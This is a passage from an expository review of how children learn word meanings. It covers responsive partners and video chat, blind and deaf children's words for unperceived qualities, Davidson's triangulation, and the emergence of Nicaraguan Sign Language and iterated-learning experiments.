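The live speakers in the Mandarin experiment were present in the room and able to respond. Video chat separates these two conditions, since the person on the screen is somewhere else but reacts to the child. *Responsive Interactions Key to Toddlers' Ability to Learn Language* (2013), a press release from the Society for Research in Child Development, summarizes an experiment by Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff. They randomly assigned 36 two-year-olds to learn new verbs from a person in the room, from a person on video chat, or from a recording of that person teaching another child. The recording contained the pauses and replies of a real conversation, but these fitted the other child's behaviour.

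*Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes how the experimenter performed an unfamiliar action, such as an odd way of turning a toy, and said "I'm meeping this toy". The children then saw two film clips side by side, only one of which showed meeping, and heard "Where is meeping?" Children taught in person or by video chat had learned the verbs and could recognize the action when someone new performed it, but those who watched the recording had not learned them. *Blicking through video chats* (Roseberry, 2011) adds that children who looked more at the speaker's eyes in the responsive conditions learned more.

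*Let's Chat* (Troseth, Strouse and colleagues, 2018) tested 176 toddlers aged 24 and 30 months, and its results differed from those of the previous experiment, which suggested that responsiveness matters and presence doesn't. A speaker put one new object in an opaque bucket and another in a transparent bin. She looked into the bucket and said, "Here's a modi! I see a modi!" Children could see the other object but not the modi, so they had to rely on her gaze to tell which one she was naming. She was either in the room or on a screen, and she either responded to the child or followed a fixed script without using the child's name or waiting for the child's attention. Afterwards another researcher asked the child four times to choose the modi from the two real objects, so guessing would give an average score of 2.

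| Speaker | Average score at 24 months (out of 4) | Average score at 30 months (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| In the room, responsive | 2.64 | 3.09 |
| In the room, unresponsive | 1.95 | 2.95 |
| On a screen, responsive | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| On a screen, unresponsive | 2.18 | 2.00 |

Both age groups scored reliably better than chance when a responsive speaker was in the room, and the older children also did so when the speaker in the room was unresponsive. No other score was reliably better than chance. At 30 months, the speaker's presence made a reliable difference, but her responsiveness did not. The younger children's scores did not differ reliably across the four conditions, so it is not clear that they needed the speaker to be both present and responsive.

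The experiments differed in ways that may explain the conflict. Roseberry and her colleagues began with several minutes of play between child and experimenter, repeated each verb 12 times and tested the children on a screen. In the study by Troseth and colleagues, the speaker used the new word only four times and did not play with the children over the video link first, and the test required the children to apply the word to real objects. The difference in testing matters for grounded meaning, because a child who connects "modi" only with a shape on a monitor has learned much less than one who can hand over a real modi.

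Troseth and colleagues suggest that toddlers don't expect what people say on a screen to relate to the room they are sitting in. Almost all the children in their study watched television regularly, and people on television never talk about the viewer's own toys. In earlier research they describe, a woman on live video spent five minutes playing with two-year-olds, chatting with their parents about a recent birthday or the family pet, and directing the children to a sticker under their own chair. The children then followed her directions to a hidden toy about as well as if she had been in the room. In another study with the same word-learning task, more children learned the word from video when a parent pointed out that the objects on the television were the same as those in the room. If this explanation is right, a responsive partner helps partly by showing the child that the words apply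 to the child's own surroundings.

Toddlers can learn a word from a speaker who is not responding to them. *Third Party Social Interaction and Word Learning from Video* reports that 64 toddlers were significantly more likely to learn an object's name when they watched the speaker tell another adult than when she addressed them directly, both in person and on video. A follow-up study suggested that toddlers learn better from taking part in or watching a social interaction than from a demonstration in which one person does all the talking.

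Responsiveness also becomes less important with age. *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading* found no advantage for a live reader over a recording that imitates an exchange with the child. Not every kind of interaction helps, either. *Touchscreens for Whom?* describes the findings on interactive media as mixed and cites cases in which young children learned less from playing a digital game than from watching a recording of someone else playing it.

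### Children who hear little speech addressed to them

In *Constructing language*, Rowland, Westermann and colleagues (2026) place social interaction within a broader theory, which they call constructivist because it holds that children build their knowledge of language from experience. The theory covers a language-ready brain, a multimodal environment, active learning and dynamic development. Children get matching information through several senses at once, and they create their own opportunities to learn by crawling towards a toy, putting it in their mouths or pointing at it. As they develop, they become able to learn in new ways. Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* attributes the speed of children's language learning to how they learn from information, not to how much of it they get.

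This kind of theory doesn't require every child to have the same sort of partner. Rowland and colleagues ask how children adapt to different cultures and languages. Most of the experiments described so far were with American children, whose parents tend to talk to them a great deal, but practices differ in many other communities.

For *Early Language Experience in a Tseltal Mayan Village* (2020), Marisa Casillas, Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson made day-long recordings of ten children under about three years old in southern Mexico. People spoke directly to these children for an average of only 3.6 minutes an hour, and the amount did not increase as the children got older. Yet the children began to babble, say words and combine them at about the ages typical of children in Western countries, which suggests that learning does not depend on large amounts of speech addressed to the child.

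Social theorists can reply that a few lively exchanges might teach a child more than hours of scattered remarks. Casillas and colleagues found that speech directed at the children came in bursts, at nearly four times the usual rate. The children were also surrounded by other people's conversations. The toddlers who learned best as onlookers show that children can learn words from such conversations, although in their case someone in a laboratory named an object clearly and repeatedly.

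Another reply is that the milestones are too coarse, since two children can say their first word at the same age and know very different numbers of words a year later. Laura Shneidman and Susan Goldin-Meadow (2012) studied another Mayan community, in Yucatán, where young children also hear much of their language as bystanders. The variety of words adults addressed to two-year-olds predicted the children's vocabulary at almost three, but the variety of overheard words did not.

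Experimental evidence also supports the benefit of responsive talk. Endevelt-Shapira and colleagues cite a trial in which researchers randomly assigned some American mothers to coaching in how to talk with their infants. These mothers used more infant-directed speech and had more back-and-forth exchanges, and their children produced more words at 18 months than the children of mothers without coaching. The coaching changed the amount and style of speech as well as its timing, so the trial does not isolate the effect of responsiveness, but it does show that something parents do when they talk with infants affects how many words the infants say.

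These replies support a weaker claim than the original. They make a good case that responsive speech helps children build a vocabulary and that children need some interaction to observe or join, but they don't show that a child has to be the person addressed most of the time.

### Autistic children who learn from screens

Some autistic children present a harder problem, because they seem to learn language with little interest in any kind of interaction. In *Noncolloquial Arabic in Tunisian Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Mikhail Kissine and colleagues (2019) studied children who used features of Modern Standard Arabic in their speech. Tunisian families talk to one another in Tunisian Arabic, and hardly anyone speaks Modern Standard Arabic to a small child, but it is the language of books, news broadcasts and many cartoons. The children had probably picked it up from television. Clinicians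 and researchers elsewhere have reported autistic children who learned English from internet videos, though their families don't use it.

In a 2023 review, *Language acquisition can be truly atypical in autism*, Kissine, Ariane Saint-Denis and Laurent Mottron argue that not all autistic children need joint attention to learn language. Some become fluent although they rarely followed anyone's gaze or pointed things out as infants. On this view, these children learn mainly by finding patterns in speech and other material that interests them.

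Typically developing children do not seem to learn language from a screen. Yusa and colleagues cite hearing children whose deaf parents tried and failed to teach them spoken English by television. If toddlers disregard screens because they have learned that screens are irrelevant to their surroundings, a child who pays less attention to whether speech is meant for anyone might learn more easily from television. This is speculative, but it would explain why only some children learn from the same recordings.

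A defender of Tomasello's account could reply that the Tunisian children had families who fed them, spoke to them and reacted to what they did, so they may have learned what words are for in one variety of Arabic and then applied that to another. The defender could add that cartoon characters also name things and answer one another, and that fluent speech doesn't guarantee understanding, since many autistic children repeat whole phrases from films before they use the words flexibly. Kissine and colleagues call their case only a "possible instance" of acquisition without interaction, which seems right. Nobody has found a child who learned what words mean without responsive people, and it would be unethical to raise a child that way to find out. But the evidence counts strongly against the idea that every child must learn most words through joint attention.

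### Davidson's triangulation

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave a different reason for thinking that other people are indispensable. His argument, in *The Second Person* (1992) and other essays, concerns what makes a thought about one thing rather than another, so it would apply even to a creature that learned effortlessly.

Davidson starts from the idea that in the simplest cases a thought is about whatever regularly causes it. A child who sees a cow and says "cow" is presumably responding to the cow. But light from the cow also forms a pattern on the child's retinas and sets off activity in the nerves. The cow, the pattern and the nerve activity are all regular causes of the word, and the response alone doesn't determine whether the child's thought is about the animal or the pattern on the retina.

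Suppose a second person is looking at the same cow. She has her own retinas and nerves, so the two causal chains meet only at the cow. If each person also notices how the other responds, they can connect those responses with their common cause. Davidson called this triangulation, after the surveyor's method of locating a point by taking bearings from two places. He believed that only creatures that have been in such a triangle can have thoughts with a definite object.

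The second person also makes mistakes possible. If two people usually respond alike to cows and one day only one of them says "cow", one of them may have got it wrong. Davidson thought that someone who had never had another person's responses to compare with her own would have no basis for distinguishing what is true from what merely seems true to her. He did not think triangulation was enough for thought. Creatures without language can react to each other and to the same object, but in his view they still don't have beliefs. He also thought a speaker's past dealings with things were essential to meaning, so he denied that Swampman, a physical duplicate of himself that suddenly comes into existence, could mean anything by its words.

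Baldwin's experiment closely resembles Davidson's triangle. A toddler uses an experimenter's response to work out which toy a word refers to. This shows how a child learns which object an adult has in mind, but not that the child's own thoughts had no definite object beforehand. In fact, to follow the experimenter's gaze, the toddler has to pick out both her face and the toy.

Bergelson and Swingley's six-month-olds are harder to reconcile with Davidson's view, because they responded correctly to words such as "banana" months before joint attention usually appears. He could answer that they were only telling one kind of thing from another, as a trained pigeon can, and were not yet thinking about bananas. That answer is consistent with his view, but it means that no measurement of where infants look could be evidence against that view.

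The Tseltal children are a weaker objection to Davidson's argument than to theories about how much speech children need. Davidson does not specify how often a person must take part in a triangle, in which two people respond to the same object and to each other, and 40 minutes a day of speech addressed to the children offers plenty of chances. Even the autistic children had people around them who responded to the same objects and to what the children did. Because Davidson requires each party to respond to the other, any of these children who took almost no notice of those responses and still meant something definite by their words would be a real counterexample. The existing evidence on how they learned to speak does not establish that they took so little notice.

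The argument has weaknesses unrelated to infants. A second observer helps to rule out retinas and nerves, which the two people don't share, but not the other candidates that worried Quine. Two people looking at a rabbit are also both looking at its ears and the side facing them, so these are shared causes of their responses too. Something else has to single out the whole animal, perhaps learners' bias towards whole objects.

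It is also unclear why the second set of responses has to come from another person. When an infant sees and grasps a spoon, two separate causal chains, one through her eye and one through her hand, meet at the spoon. She can also discover a mistake this way, when she reaches for a spoon and it is further away than it looked. Davidson would say that she has only changed her behaviour, and that to recognize a mistake as a mistake she needs the idea of how things are regardless of how they seem to her. His critics can grant that she needs this idea and still ask why only another person could give it to her.

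## Blind and deaf children learning words for what they cannot perceive

A child born blind can learn "spoon" by holding one. It is harder to explain how the child learns words such as "look", "see" and "blue", which concern an experience the child has never had. Landau and Gleitman (1984), in *The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms to a Blind Child*, followed the speech of three blind children from about 18 months to five years. After a mild initial delay, the children's language developed normally. They said words like "look" from about 30 months, as early and as often as sighted children do.

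### What "look" meant to a blind three-year-old

To find out what the children meant by "look" and "touch", Landau and Gleitman gave the same instructions to a blind three-year-old girl and four blindfolded sighted children of her age. When told to look at a table, the sighted children turned their covered eyes towards it. They did this even when told to look with their hands, and then moved their hands pointlessly, such as by pressing their palms together. The blind girl kept her head still and ran her hands all over the table. When told to touch it, she only tapped or banged it. When told to touch it but not look at it, she banged it, and she explored all its surfaces once she was told she could now look.

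Landau and Gleitman concluded that all these children understood "look" to mean exploring something with the sense they mainly used to identify objects. Murphy (1987), in *A blind child's meaning for look*, repeated these experiments with a totally blind three-year-old boy, who also used his hands when told to look.

The girl knew that seeing worked differently for sighted people. When asked to let her mother touch an object, she put it in her mother's hand, but when asked to let her mother see it, she usually held it up at a distance. When asked to show the back of her trousers, she turned her back to the viewer, whichever way she had been facing. When told to keep her mother from seeing an object, she put her body between them.

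Philosophers and educators had long thought such understanding impossible. John Locke argued in 1690 that no explanation could enable a blind person to understand light and colour. The psychologist Thomas Cutsforth called blind children's words for visual things "verbalisms". He believed that using words without any sensory basis seriously harmed the children's thinking (Chauvey, Hatwell and colleagues, 2012, *Lexical References to Sensory Modalities in Verbal Descriptions of People and Objects*). The girl's "see" was more than a verbalism, since she acted on it to show her mother an object or hide it from her. She understood that sight works at a distance, in a direction and only when nothing is in the way. The experiments could not show whether she had any idea what seeing is like.

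Landau and Gleitman also asked how the blind girl could have learned "look" and "see". They examined 15 hours of video of her mother talking to her before she used these verbs freely. Her mother said them when the girl had something in her hand or within reach, but she said almost every other common verb then too. Having an object in hand or within reach could distinguish "look" from "come", but not from "play" or "put".

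The mother's sentences contained the missing information. Among her common verbs, only "look" and "see" came before a whole clause, as in "Let's see if Granny's home", and only verbs like "give" and "put" appeared with both an object and the place or person it was going to. Together, sentence structure and the nearness of objects distinguished every common verb from the others. Using sentence structure to learn verb meanings is called syntactic bootstrapping. The mother's speech made this possible, but it doesn't show that the girl learned this way.

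### Colour and sound words before age two

Measuring how much harder it is to learn a word without the relevant sense requires more than two or three children. In *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, Campbell, Davis and colleagues (2025) compared 36 children blind from birth with 72 sighted children, using checklists on which parents had marked the words their children said. They matched each blind child with two sighted children who said the same number of words. Most blind children start with a smaller vocabulary for their age, so the blind children were older, at 32 months on average compared with 24. The researchers adjusted for the age difference.

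One study compared blind and sighted children's use of ten visual words, such as "see", "dark" and "blue", ten auditory words, such as "loud" and "meow", and ten abstract words, such as "think" and "tomorrow". Blind children were less likely than sighted children to say the visual words, but the groups did not differ reliably on the auditory or abstract words.

Campbell and colleagues made similar comparisons for deaf children. They matched 20 children who had cochlear implants and were learning spoken English with 40 hearing children. They also matched 36 deaf children who began learning American Sign Language late, from hearing parents, with 72 who had learned it from a deaf parent since birth.

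| Children compared | What the figure measures | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted and blind | How much wider the gap between the groups was for visual than for auditory words | 7.08 |
| Hearing and deaf, spoken English | The hearing children's overall advantage, adjusted for age | 14.35 |
| Hearing and deaf, spoken English | How much wider that gap was for abstract than for visual words | 2.43 |
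| Deaf signers, early and late | Advantage of visual over abstract signs | 4.79 |
| Deaf signers, early and late | Advantage of visual over auditory signs | 6.39 |

The odds of a word are the chance that a child says it divided by the chance that the child doesn't. If sighted children had an even chance of saying "blue" and the odds were seven times lower for blind children, blind children would have about a one in eight chance of saying it. Sighted children would then be about four times as likely to say the word, not seven times.

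The results for deaf children are harder to interpret. Those learning spoken English were less likely than hearing children to say words of each of the three kinds, and the gap was no wider for auditory words than for visual ones. They had little or no access to speech until they received their implants, at 8 to 35 months, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of missing sounds from the effect of missing language. All the signers were deaf, so without hearing children for comparison, it is unclear whether deafness explains why they used few auditory signs. Two of the six auditory signs were "radio" and "hearing aid", which few toddlers, deaf or hearing, may need. The evidence that lacking a sense hinders children from learning words related to it therefore comes mainly from the blind children.

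Even so, some blind children said colour words at 16 months, and some deaf children signed "hear" at 18 months. Children can start using a word without perceiving what it names, though perceiving it makes the word easier to learn. Blind children may also have less use for "blue" than for other words. Campbell and colleagues cite evidence that parents of blind children use visual words about as often as other parents do, so the gap probably isn't due to blind children rarely hearing them.

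Parents' reports could be biased in either direction. A parent may assume that a blind child can't be saying "blue", or may remember the word better because it was surprising. A checklist also doesn't show what the child means by a word.

Campbell and colleagues pooled the deaf and hearing children and found that the odds of saying a given word were 6.42 times higher for those with access to a language from birth than for those with later access. The difference was about the same for visual and abstract words. Deaf children with later access could see colours as well as other children could, so perceiving what a word names is not enough to learn the word without access to a language.

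### What blind and deaf adults know

Chauvey and colleagues describe a study in which the psychologist Susanna Millar read pairs of words, such as "snow" and "black", to children aged 8 to 13 and asked whether the words went together. Children blind from birth made errors on 4 percent of the pairs, and sighted children on 2 percent. A child could answer correctly by remembering that people call snow "white", so researchers have given blind adults tasks that are harder to solve from memory.

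Marina Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted adults how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning, including verbs of seeing, such as "peek" and "stare", and verbs of light, such as "flash" and "glow". The two groups gave almost the same answers, with a correlation of 0.90. Both treated peeking as brief, staring as long and intense, and a flash as more intense than a glow.

Blind adults can also know how colours relate to one another. In a 1978 experiment described in The American Scholar's *Describing a Visual World Without Vision*, Gloria Marmor gave participants 36 cards, each naming two colours, and asked them to rank the pairs by similarity. In such experiments, some blind people's judgments produce an arrangement resembling the colour wheel.

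Armin Saysani, Michael Corballis and Paul Corballis (2021) asked 12 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to rate nine colours on 17 scales, such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe. Some blind participants answered much like sighted ones and others did not, so a group average can hide large differences between individuals.

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave 20 blind and 20 sighted adults the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, and asked them to sort the animals by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but at only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people grouped polar bears, sheep and swans together as white, but the blind group formed no consistent colour groups.

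Blind and sighted participants also differed on details of texture. Half of the blind participants said that a hippopotamus has fur, whereas nearly all the sighted participants said it has skin. Blind participants were more likely to say that sharks have scales, which is true, though the scales are too fine to see easily.

Deaf adults know a good deal about sound. Campbell and colleagues describe an experiment in which deaf signers felt recorded sounds as vibrations and gave descriptions for 95 percent of them, sometimes naming the source. In another experiment, deaf adults rated words as less strongly associated with hearing than hearing adults did. But *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) points out that participants were asked how far "you" can experience the thing by hearing, so the deaf participants may have been reporting their own deafness rather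 than their knowledge of the thing.

### Description, inference and word statistics

Kim and colleagues argue against the simplest explanation, that blind people remember what sighted people tell them, such as that elephants are grey. They point out that colour is the easiest of the three properties to describe. Sighted participants could label their colour groups in a word or two, but gave long and inconsistent descriptions of shapes. If blind people learned mainly from descriptions, they should agree with sighted people most about colour, but colour was the property they agreed on least.

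Kim and colleagues think that blind people infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that flamingos are birds can infer that they have feathers and wings, but not that they are pink. In one task, participants chose which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe was shaped least like the other two. Most sighted people chose the parrot, which lacks a long neck and long legs. Most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

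The argument assumes that people often mention what is easy to describe. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, checked this in 750 million words of film and television subtitles. For 23 of the 30 animals, the colour mentioned most often was not the typical one. People have little reason to mention that an elephant is grey, but they talk about white elephants. If blind people learned from descriptions, we would therefore expect them to know animal colours poorly, as they do. Ostarek and colleagues add that inference needs a starting point, since a blind person must first learn, probably from language, that an ostrich is a bird.

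The evidence for inference stands despite that objection, and has since grown stronger. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various manufactured objects were likely to have. Both groups estimated more colours for a fairy-tale book than for an instruction manual. Blind participants' estimates correlated strongly (0.82) with separate ratings of how useful it is for each object to be colourful. One blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention. Few people are likely to have been told how many colours an instruction manual has, so participants probably didn't answer from remembered descriptions.

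A learner might also learn what things look like from which words occur together, without reasoning about it. *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* (Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan, 2019) used programs that learn from text by predicting which words occur near each other. These programs represent each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, and words that occur near similar words get similar vectors. The vectors partly predicted how both blind and sighted people sorted the animals, though less well for colour than for shape. For Bedny's verbs, they correlated at 0.63 with blind people's judgments and 0.59 with sighted people's.

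Kim, Elli and Bedny, in *Reply to Lewis et al* (2019), answered that blind and sighted people agree with each other more than either group agrees with the programs. The programs also made mistakes that no person made, such as attributing feathers to goldfish. Kim, Elli and Bedny accept that language is a key source of this knowledge, but disagree with Lewis et al. about whether people use language to learn what things look like by reasoning about kinds of things or by tracking which words occur together.

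van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021), in *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, applied similar vectors to the colour ratings collected by Saysani and his colleagues. Subtracting the vector for "cold" from the vector for "hot" gives a direction from cold to hot. They then measured how far the vector for "blue" points in that direction:

position of "blue" = cos(hot − cold, blue)

The result is the cosine of the angle between the two, so a value near 1 would put blue at the hot end and a value near −1 would put it at the cold end. With vectors learned from fiction, moving one standard deviation along such a scale predicted a change of 0.68 standard deviations in sighted people's ratings and 0.46 in blind people's. Word statistics thus predicted sighted people's ratings better than those of blind people, who had only language to go on. This may be partly because sighted people's ratings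 were more consistent with one another.

To find out which sentences the predictions depended on, van Paridon and colleagues removed sentences from the fiction and retrained the vectors. Removing every sentence that contained both a colour and one of the adjectives made no meaningful difference to the predictions. But the predictions became much worse when they removed sentences containing any of 242 words that people had given when asked to name something that fits both a colour and an adjective, such as something red and fast. The links between colours and adjectives therefore seem to come largely from words for particular things. For example, "yellow" may be linked to "ripe" because both occur with "banana".

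### Whether language can do this by itself

These findings fit two accounts. In the first, language alone can carry perceptual meaning, so anyone who learned enough about how people use "blue" would know what it means. In the second, language can carry perceptual meaning only through indirect grounding, where a word like Harnad's "zebra" is connected to the world by other words that the learner already understands through touch, hearing, action and other people.

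Much of the evidence that seems to favour language alone fits indirect grounding just as well. The girl who explored the table with her hands was looking by touch. A blind person can learn that ripe bananas are yellow, and knows from touch and taste what ripeness is. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (Ostarek and Bottini, 2021) makes a similar point about verbs of light and seeing. The differences that mattered most in Bedny's experiment were in intensity and steadiness, which also vary in sounds, so blind people could understand "flash" and "glow" partly through hearing.

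*Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) reports that blind adults gestured less often than sighted adults for animals and for objects too large to handle, but equally often for objects they could handle. Blind people's knowledge is closer to that of sighted people when they can learn about something by touch.

Colour is a better test because no other sense detects it. A blind person might still privately connect it with something felt or heard, like the man Locke described, who thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Ostarek and Bottini consider this unlikely because of two brain-imaging experiments. In sighted people, activity in a visual area reflected how similar two colours were, whereas in blind people, activity in a region associated with language and abstract knowledge did. They conclude that people can understand a concept without reactivating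 sensory experience of it, though somewhat cautiously, because imaging shows only correlations.

Blind and deaf children's ability to learn words for things they cannot perceive counts against the idea that every word needs its own sensory experience. It is consistent with indirect grounding, which requires only that some of the learner's other words be grounded in sensory experience. For example, a blind adult may know that blue is a colour, that surfaces have colours and that ripe bananas are yellow. That person has also handled surfaces and eaten bananas, so "surface" and "banana" are connected to sensory experience.

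Researchers could separate the two accounts only by studying a learner who has language but has never had any other contact with the world. Blindness and deafness each remove only one sense. Even someone born both deaf and blind could feel objects, act on them and communicate by touch, which is all that indirect grounding requires. Helen Keller's case is even weaker evidence that language alone is enough, because she was not born deaf or blind.

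A language model trained only on text comes closer to being a learner without senses, and Hauptman and colleagues found that one version of GPT-4 gave estimates of colourfulness that correlated at 0.5 with those of blind people. Defenders of indirect grounding allow that a system without senses could give the right answers, but they deny that its words would be about anything. Comparing the model with blind people can therefore settle the dispute only if both sides first agree on what meaning requires beyond answering questions well.

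Harnad's test, whether a speaker can pick out what a word refers to, gives different results for different visual words. The blind girl could show her mother a toy or hide it from her, which is good evidence that her word "see" was connected to seeing. A blind adult may know that blue is a cold colour and resembles green, but to find the blue cup among several of the same shape she has to ask a sighted person, much as Putnam's speaker relies on experts for "elm".

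## Deaf children in Nicaragua who created a language

The blind and deaf children described so far all had access at some point to an existing language. Some deaf children don't, because they can't hear enough speech to learn it, their hearing parents don't sign, and they never meet anyone who does. These children create their own system of gestures to communicate, called homesign.

### Homesign

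The psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow has studied homesigners since the 1970s. *The relevance of words and the language/communication divide* describes how the children in her research built up a large set of gestures, each with its own meaning. A child would try a gesture, and the family had to infer from the situation what it meant. If they couldn't, the child changed the gesture or gave it up. Young homesigners refer to actions with gestures that resemble them, but prefer to refer to other things by pointing, according to *Creating a communication system from scratch*. Both methods connect a sign to the world without using other signs, so these children never face the problem of Harnad's learner, who has only a dictionary.

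Homesigners also combine their gestures in regular ways. *Gestural communication in deaf children* reports on four children who were between 16 months and three years old when the research began. Each child put gestures in a consistent order, expressed some parts of an event more often than others, and joined simple statements into longer ones.

*The resilience of structure built around the predicate* tested whether deaf children copy these patterns from the gestures their hearing parents make while speaking. Deaf children in Turkey and the United States used the same ordering to show who did what to whom, and most of the patterns in their gestures were missing from their parents' gestures. In *Deaf homesigners can create the foundations of phonetics and phonology*, Kita, Brentari and Goldin-Meadow (2025) compared the handshapes of deaf children with those of their hearing mothers. They argue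 that homesigners can create even the beginnings of a phonology, the stock of meaningless units from which a language builds its signs.

Some of this structure takes years to develop. Coppola and Brentari (2014), in *From iconic handshapes to grammatical contrasts*, followed a Nicaraguan homesigner they call Julio from the age of seven to twelve. Many sign languages use handshape to show whether anyone is causing an event. If someone moves a book, the signer's hand takes the shape of a hand holding a book, and if the book falls by itself, the hand represents the book. Julio used a holding handshape for 82 percent of events that someone caused, but an object handshape for only 49 percent of events that no one caused. Adult homesigners as a group make the distinction much as sign language users do.

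Homesigners' mothers often understand them poorly. Carrigan and Coppola (2016) showed homesigners' descriptions, out of context, to the homesigners' mothers and to deaf native signers of American Sign Language who had never seen these gesture systems. The ASL signers understood more than the mothers did. Carrigan and Coppola conclude that the gestures have a structure that the mothers don't fully notice, and that homesigners therefore can't have developed it by working out how to communicate with their families. The conclusion is persuasive for structure but doesn't extend to the meanings of single gestures. At home a mother can usually see what her child is gesturing about, so the two can agree on a sign for "ball" even if she never notices the order of her child's signs.

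### The schools in Managua

A homesigner has no community that shares their gesture system. Hearing relatives use the gestures with the homesigner but never with one another. According to *Children creating core properties of language* (Senghas, Kita and Özyürek, 2004), most deaf Nicaraguans were in this situation before the 1970s. Families kept them at home, the few schools and clinics took only small numbers of deaf people, and no sign language developed.

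In 1977 an expanded primary school for special education opened in Managua, and a vocational school followed in 1981. The programmes began with about 50 deaf students and had more than 200 by 1981. The teachers taught in Spanish, with little success. The students developed a system of gestures to talk to one another and kept using it outside school. By the mid-1980s deaf adolescents were meeting every weekend, and each year new children learned the system from those already there. By 2004 about 800 people, aged 4 to 45, used what is now called Nicaraguan Sign Language.

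*Community interactions and phonemic inventories in emerging sign languages* (Brentari, Ergin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of contact in this history. The first students had horizontal contact, in which homesigners meet and communicate as equals. Later arrivals also had vertical contact, because they could learn from fluent signers. Earlier research it cites found that signs vary less among people with horizontal contact than among homesigners, and less still among people with vertical contact. Agreement on which sign means what therefore began with the first group, before there were fluent signers to learn from.

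Brentari and colleagues also compared Nicaraguan Sign Language with Central Taurus Sign Language, a Turkish village language of about the same age. The village language's set of handshapes changed more slowly. One likely reason is that it gains a new deaf learner only when a deaf infant is born in the community, whereas the schools in Managua took in groups of children every year. Villagers also know one another well and can leave more unstated, so the number of young learners may not fully explain the difference.

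### Manner and path

Senghas and colleagues compared how signers who had joined the community at different times described movement. A movement has a manner, such as rolling, and a path, such as going down. The two happen together, and a gesture can imitate both at once if the hand turns as it descends. English uses separate words in sequence, as in "roll down".

Thirty deaf signers took part, ten from each of three cohorts, and all had started signing by the age of six. Each watched a cartoon and told its story to another signer. In one scene, according to Siegal's commentary on the study, a cat that has swallowed a bowling ball wobbles down a steep road. Ten hearing Nicaraguans told the story in Spanish, and the researchers analysed their gestures but not their speech. For descriptions that included both manner and path, the table gives the average share that expressed them in each way.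 A few descriptions used both ways, so a row can add up to more than 100 percent.

| Group | Manner and path in one movement | Manner and path in separate movements |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing speakers' gestures | 100% | 0% |
| First cohort (joined before 1984) | 73% | 27% |
| Second cohort (joined 1984–1993) | 32% | 78% |
| Third cohort (joined after 1993) | 38% | 73% |

The first cohort began to sign manner and path separately, which none of the hearing speakers did in their gestures. The second cohort made this the usual form, and the third kept it.

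Using separate signs creates ambiguity, because "roll" followed by "descend" could mean that something rolled and then went down. Signers could avoid this by repeating the first sign after the second, as in "roll descend roll", to show that both belonged to one event. Seventeen of the 30 signers, including four from the first cohort, used this pattern to link parts of an event, and the hearing speakers never did. A signer can also put the whole sequence inside another pair of signs, as in "waddle roll descend roll waddle". Separate signs can thus be combined in ways that a single imitative movement can't.

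*The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)* (Brentari, Goldin-Meadow and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar change in how signers show that someone caused an event and that several objects were involved. Second-cohort signers were more likely than homesigners or first-cohort signers to use a sequence of verbs. When homesigners and first-cohort signers used a sequence, they tended to express both meanings in at least one of its verbs. Second-cohort signers did this just as often as they split the meanings between separate verbs.

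Senghas and colleagues attribute the difference between the cohorts to age. When the second cohort changed the language in the mid-1980s, the first cohort were already adolescents, and they never fully took up the changes. The researchers infer that children can break down and recombine signs in a way that older learners can't. But the first cohort had also been signing in their own way for years, so they may not have fully taken up the changes because of habit rather than a lost ability to learn them.

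### Languages passed along a chain of adults

Researchers can't repeat what happened in the Managua schools, but they can pass a small invented language from one learner to the next. Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) did this in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* to study iterated learning, in which people learn a behaviour by observing others who learned it the same way.

The experimenters told students they would be learning an alien language. It had labels for 27 pictures, which combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement. Each label was at first a different random string of two to four syllables, so the labels gave no clue to their meanings. The first student in a chain studied 14 of the pictures with their labels and then had to type a label for each of the 27. That student's answers, including any mistakes, became the language the next student learned,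 and so on for ten students. None of them knew they were learning from another person's answers.

In four such chains the languages became much easier to learn. Some later students reproduced their predecessor's language perfectly, even for pictures they had never studied, because the languages had lost most of their words. The four chains ended with two, four, five and four words. All four lost their distinctions of colour, and one student remarked that "color is not important to these aliens". In one chain "tuge" came to mean anything moving horizontally and "poi" anything spiralling, and only bouncing objects had different words for different shapes.

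A language with four words for 27 pictures is easy to learn but not much use for telling someone which picture to pick. In a second experiment, Kirby and colleagues therefore filtered the training material so that if a label had come to stand for several pictures, the next student saw it with only one of them. The students didn't know this and had the same task as before, but the four chains ended with 12 to 23 words. In at least one chain, labels came to have three parts, one each for colour, shape and movement, so a student could work out the label for a new picture from labels she already knew.

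The filter was an artificial substitute for the need to be understood. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) describes a later experiment with real communication, in which two people learned the same language and then played a game where one typed a label and the other had to pick out the right picture. The next pair then learned the labels they had used. These languages also developed labels made of meaningful parts. When a single pair kept playing and nobody new had to learn the language, the original random labels hardly changed. Those labels already distinguished the pictures, so once the two people had memorised them, they had no reason to make them systematic.

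In these experiments, labels with reusable parts appeared when a language had to be both learnable and useful for communication. Pressure to be learnable alone produced languages with too few words, and pressure to communicate alone preserved a list of unrelated words. Nicaraguan Sign Language was under both pressures from the time the second cohort arrived, because the children used it with one another all day and new children kept having to learn it.

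### Inborn capacity or repeated learning

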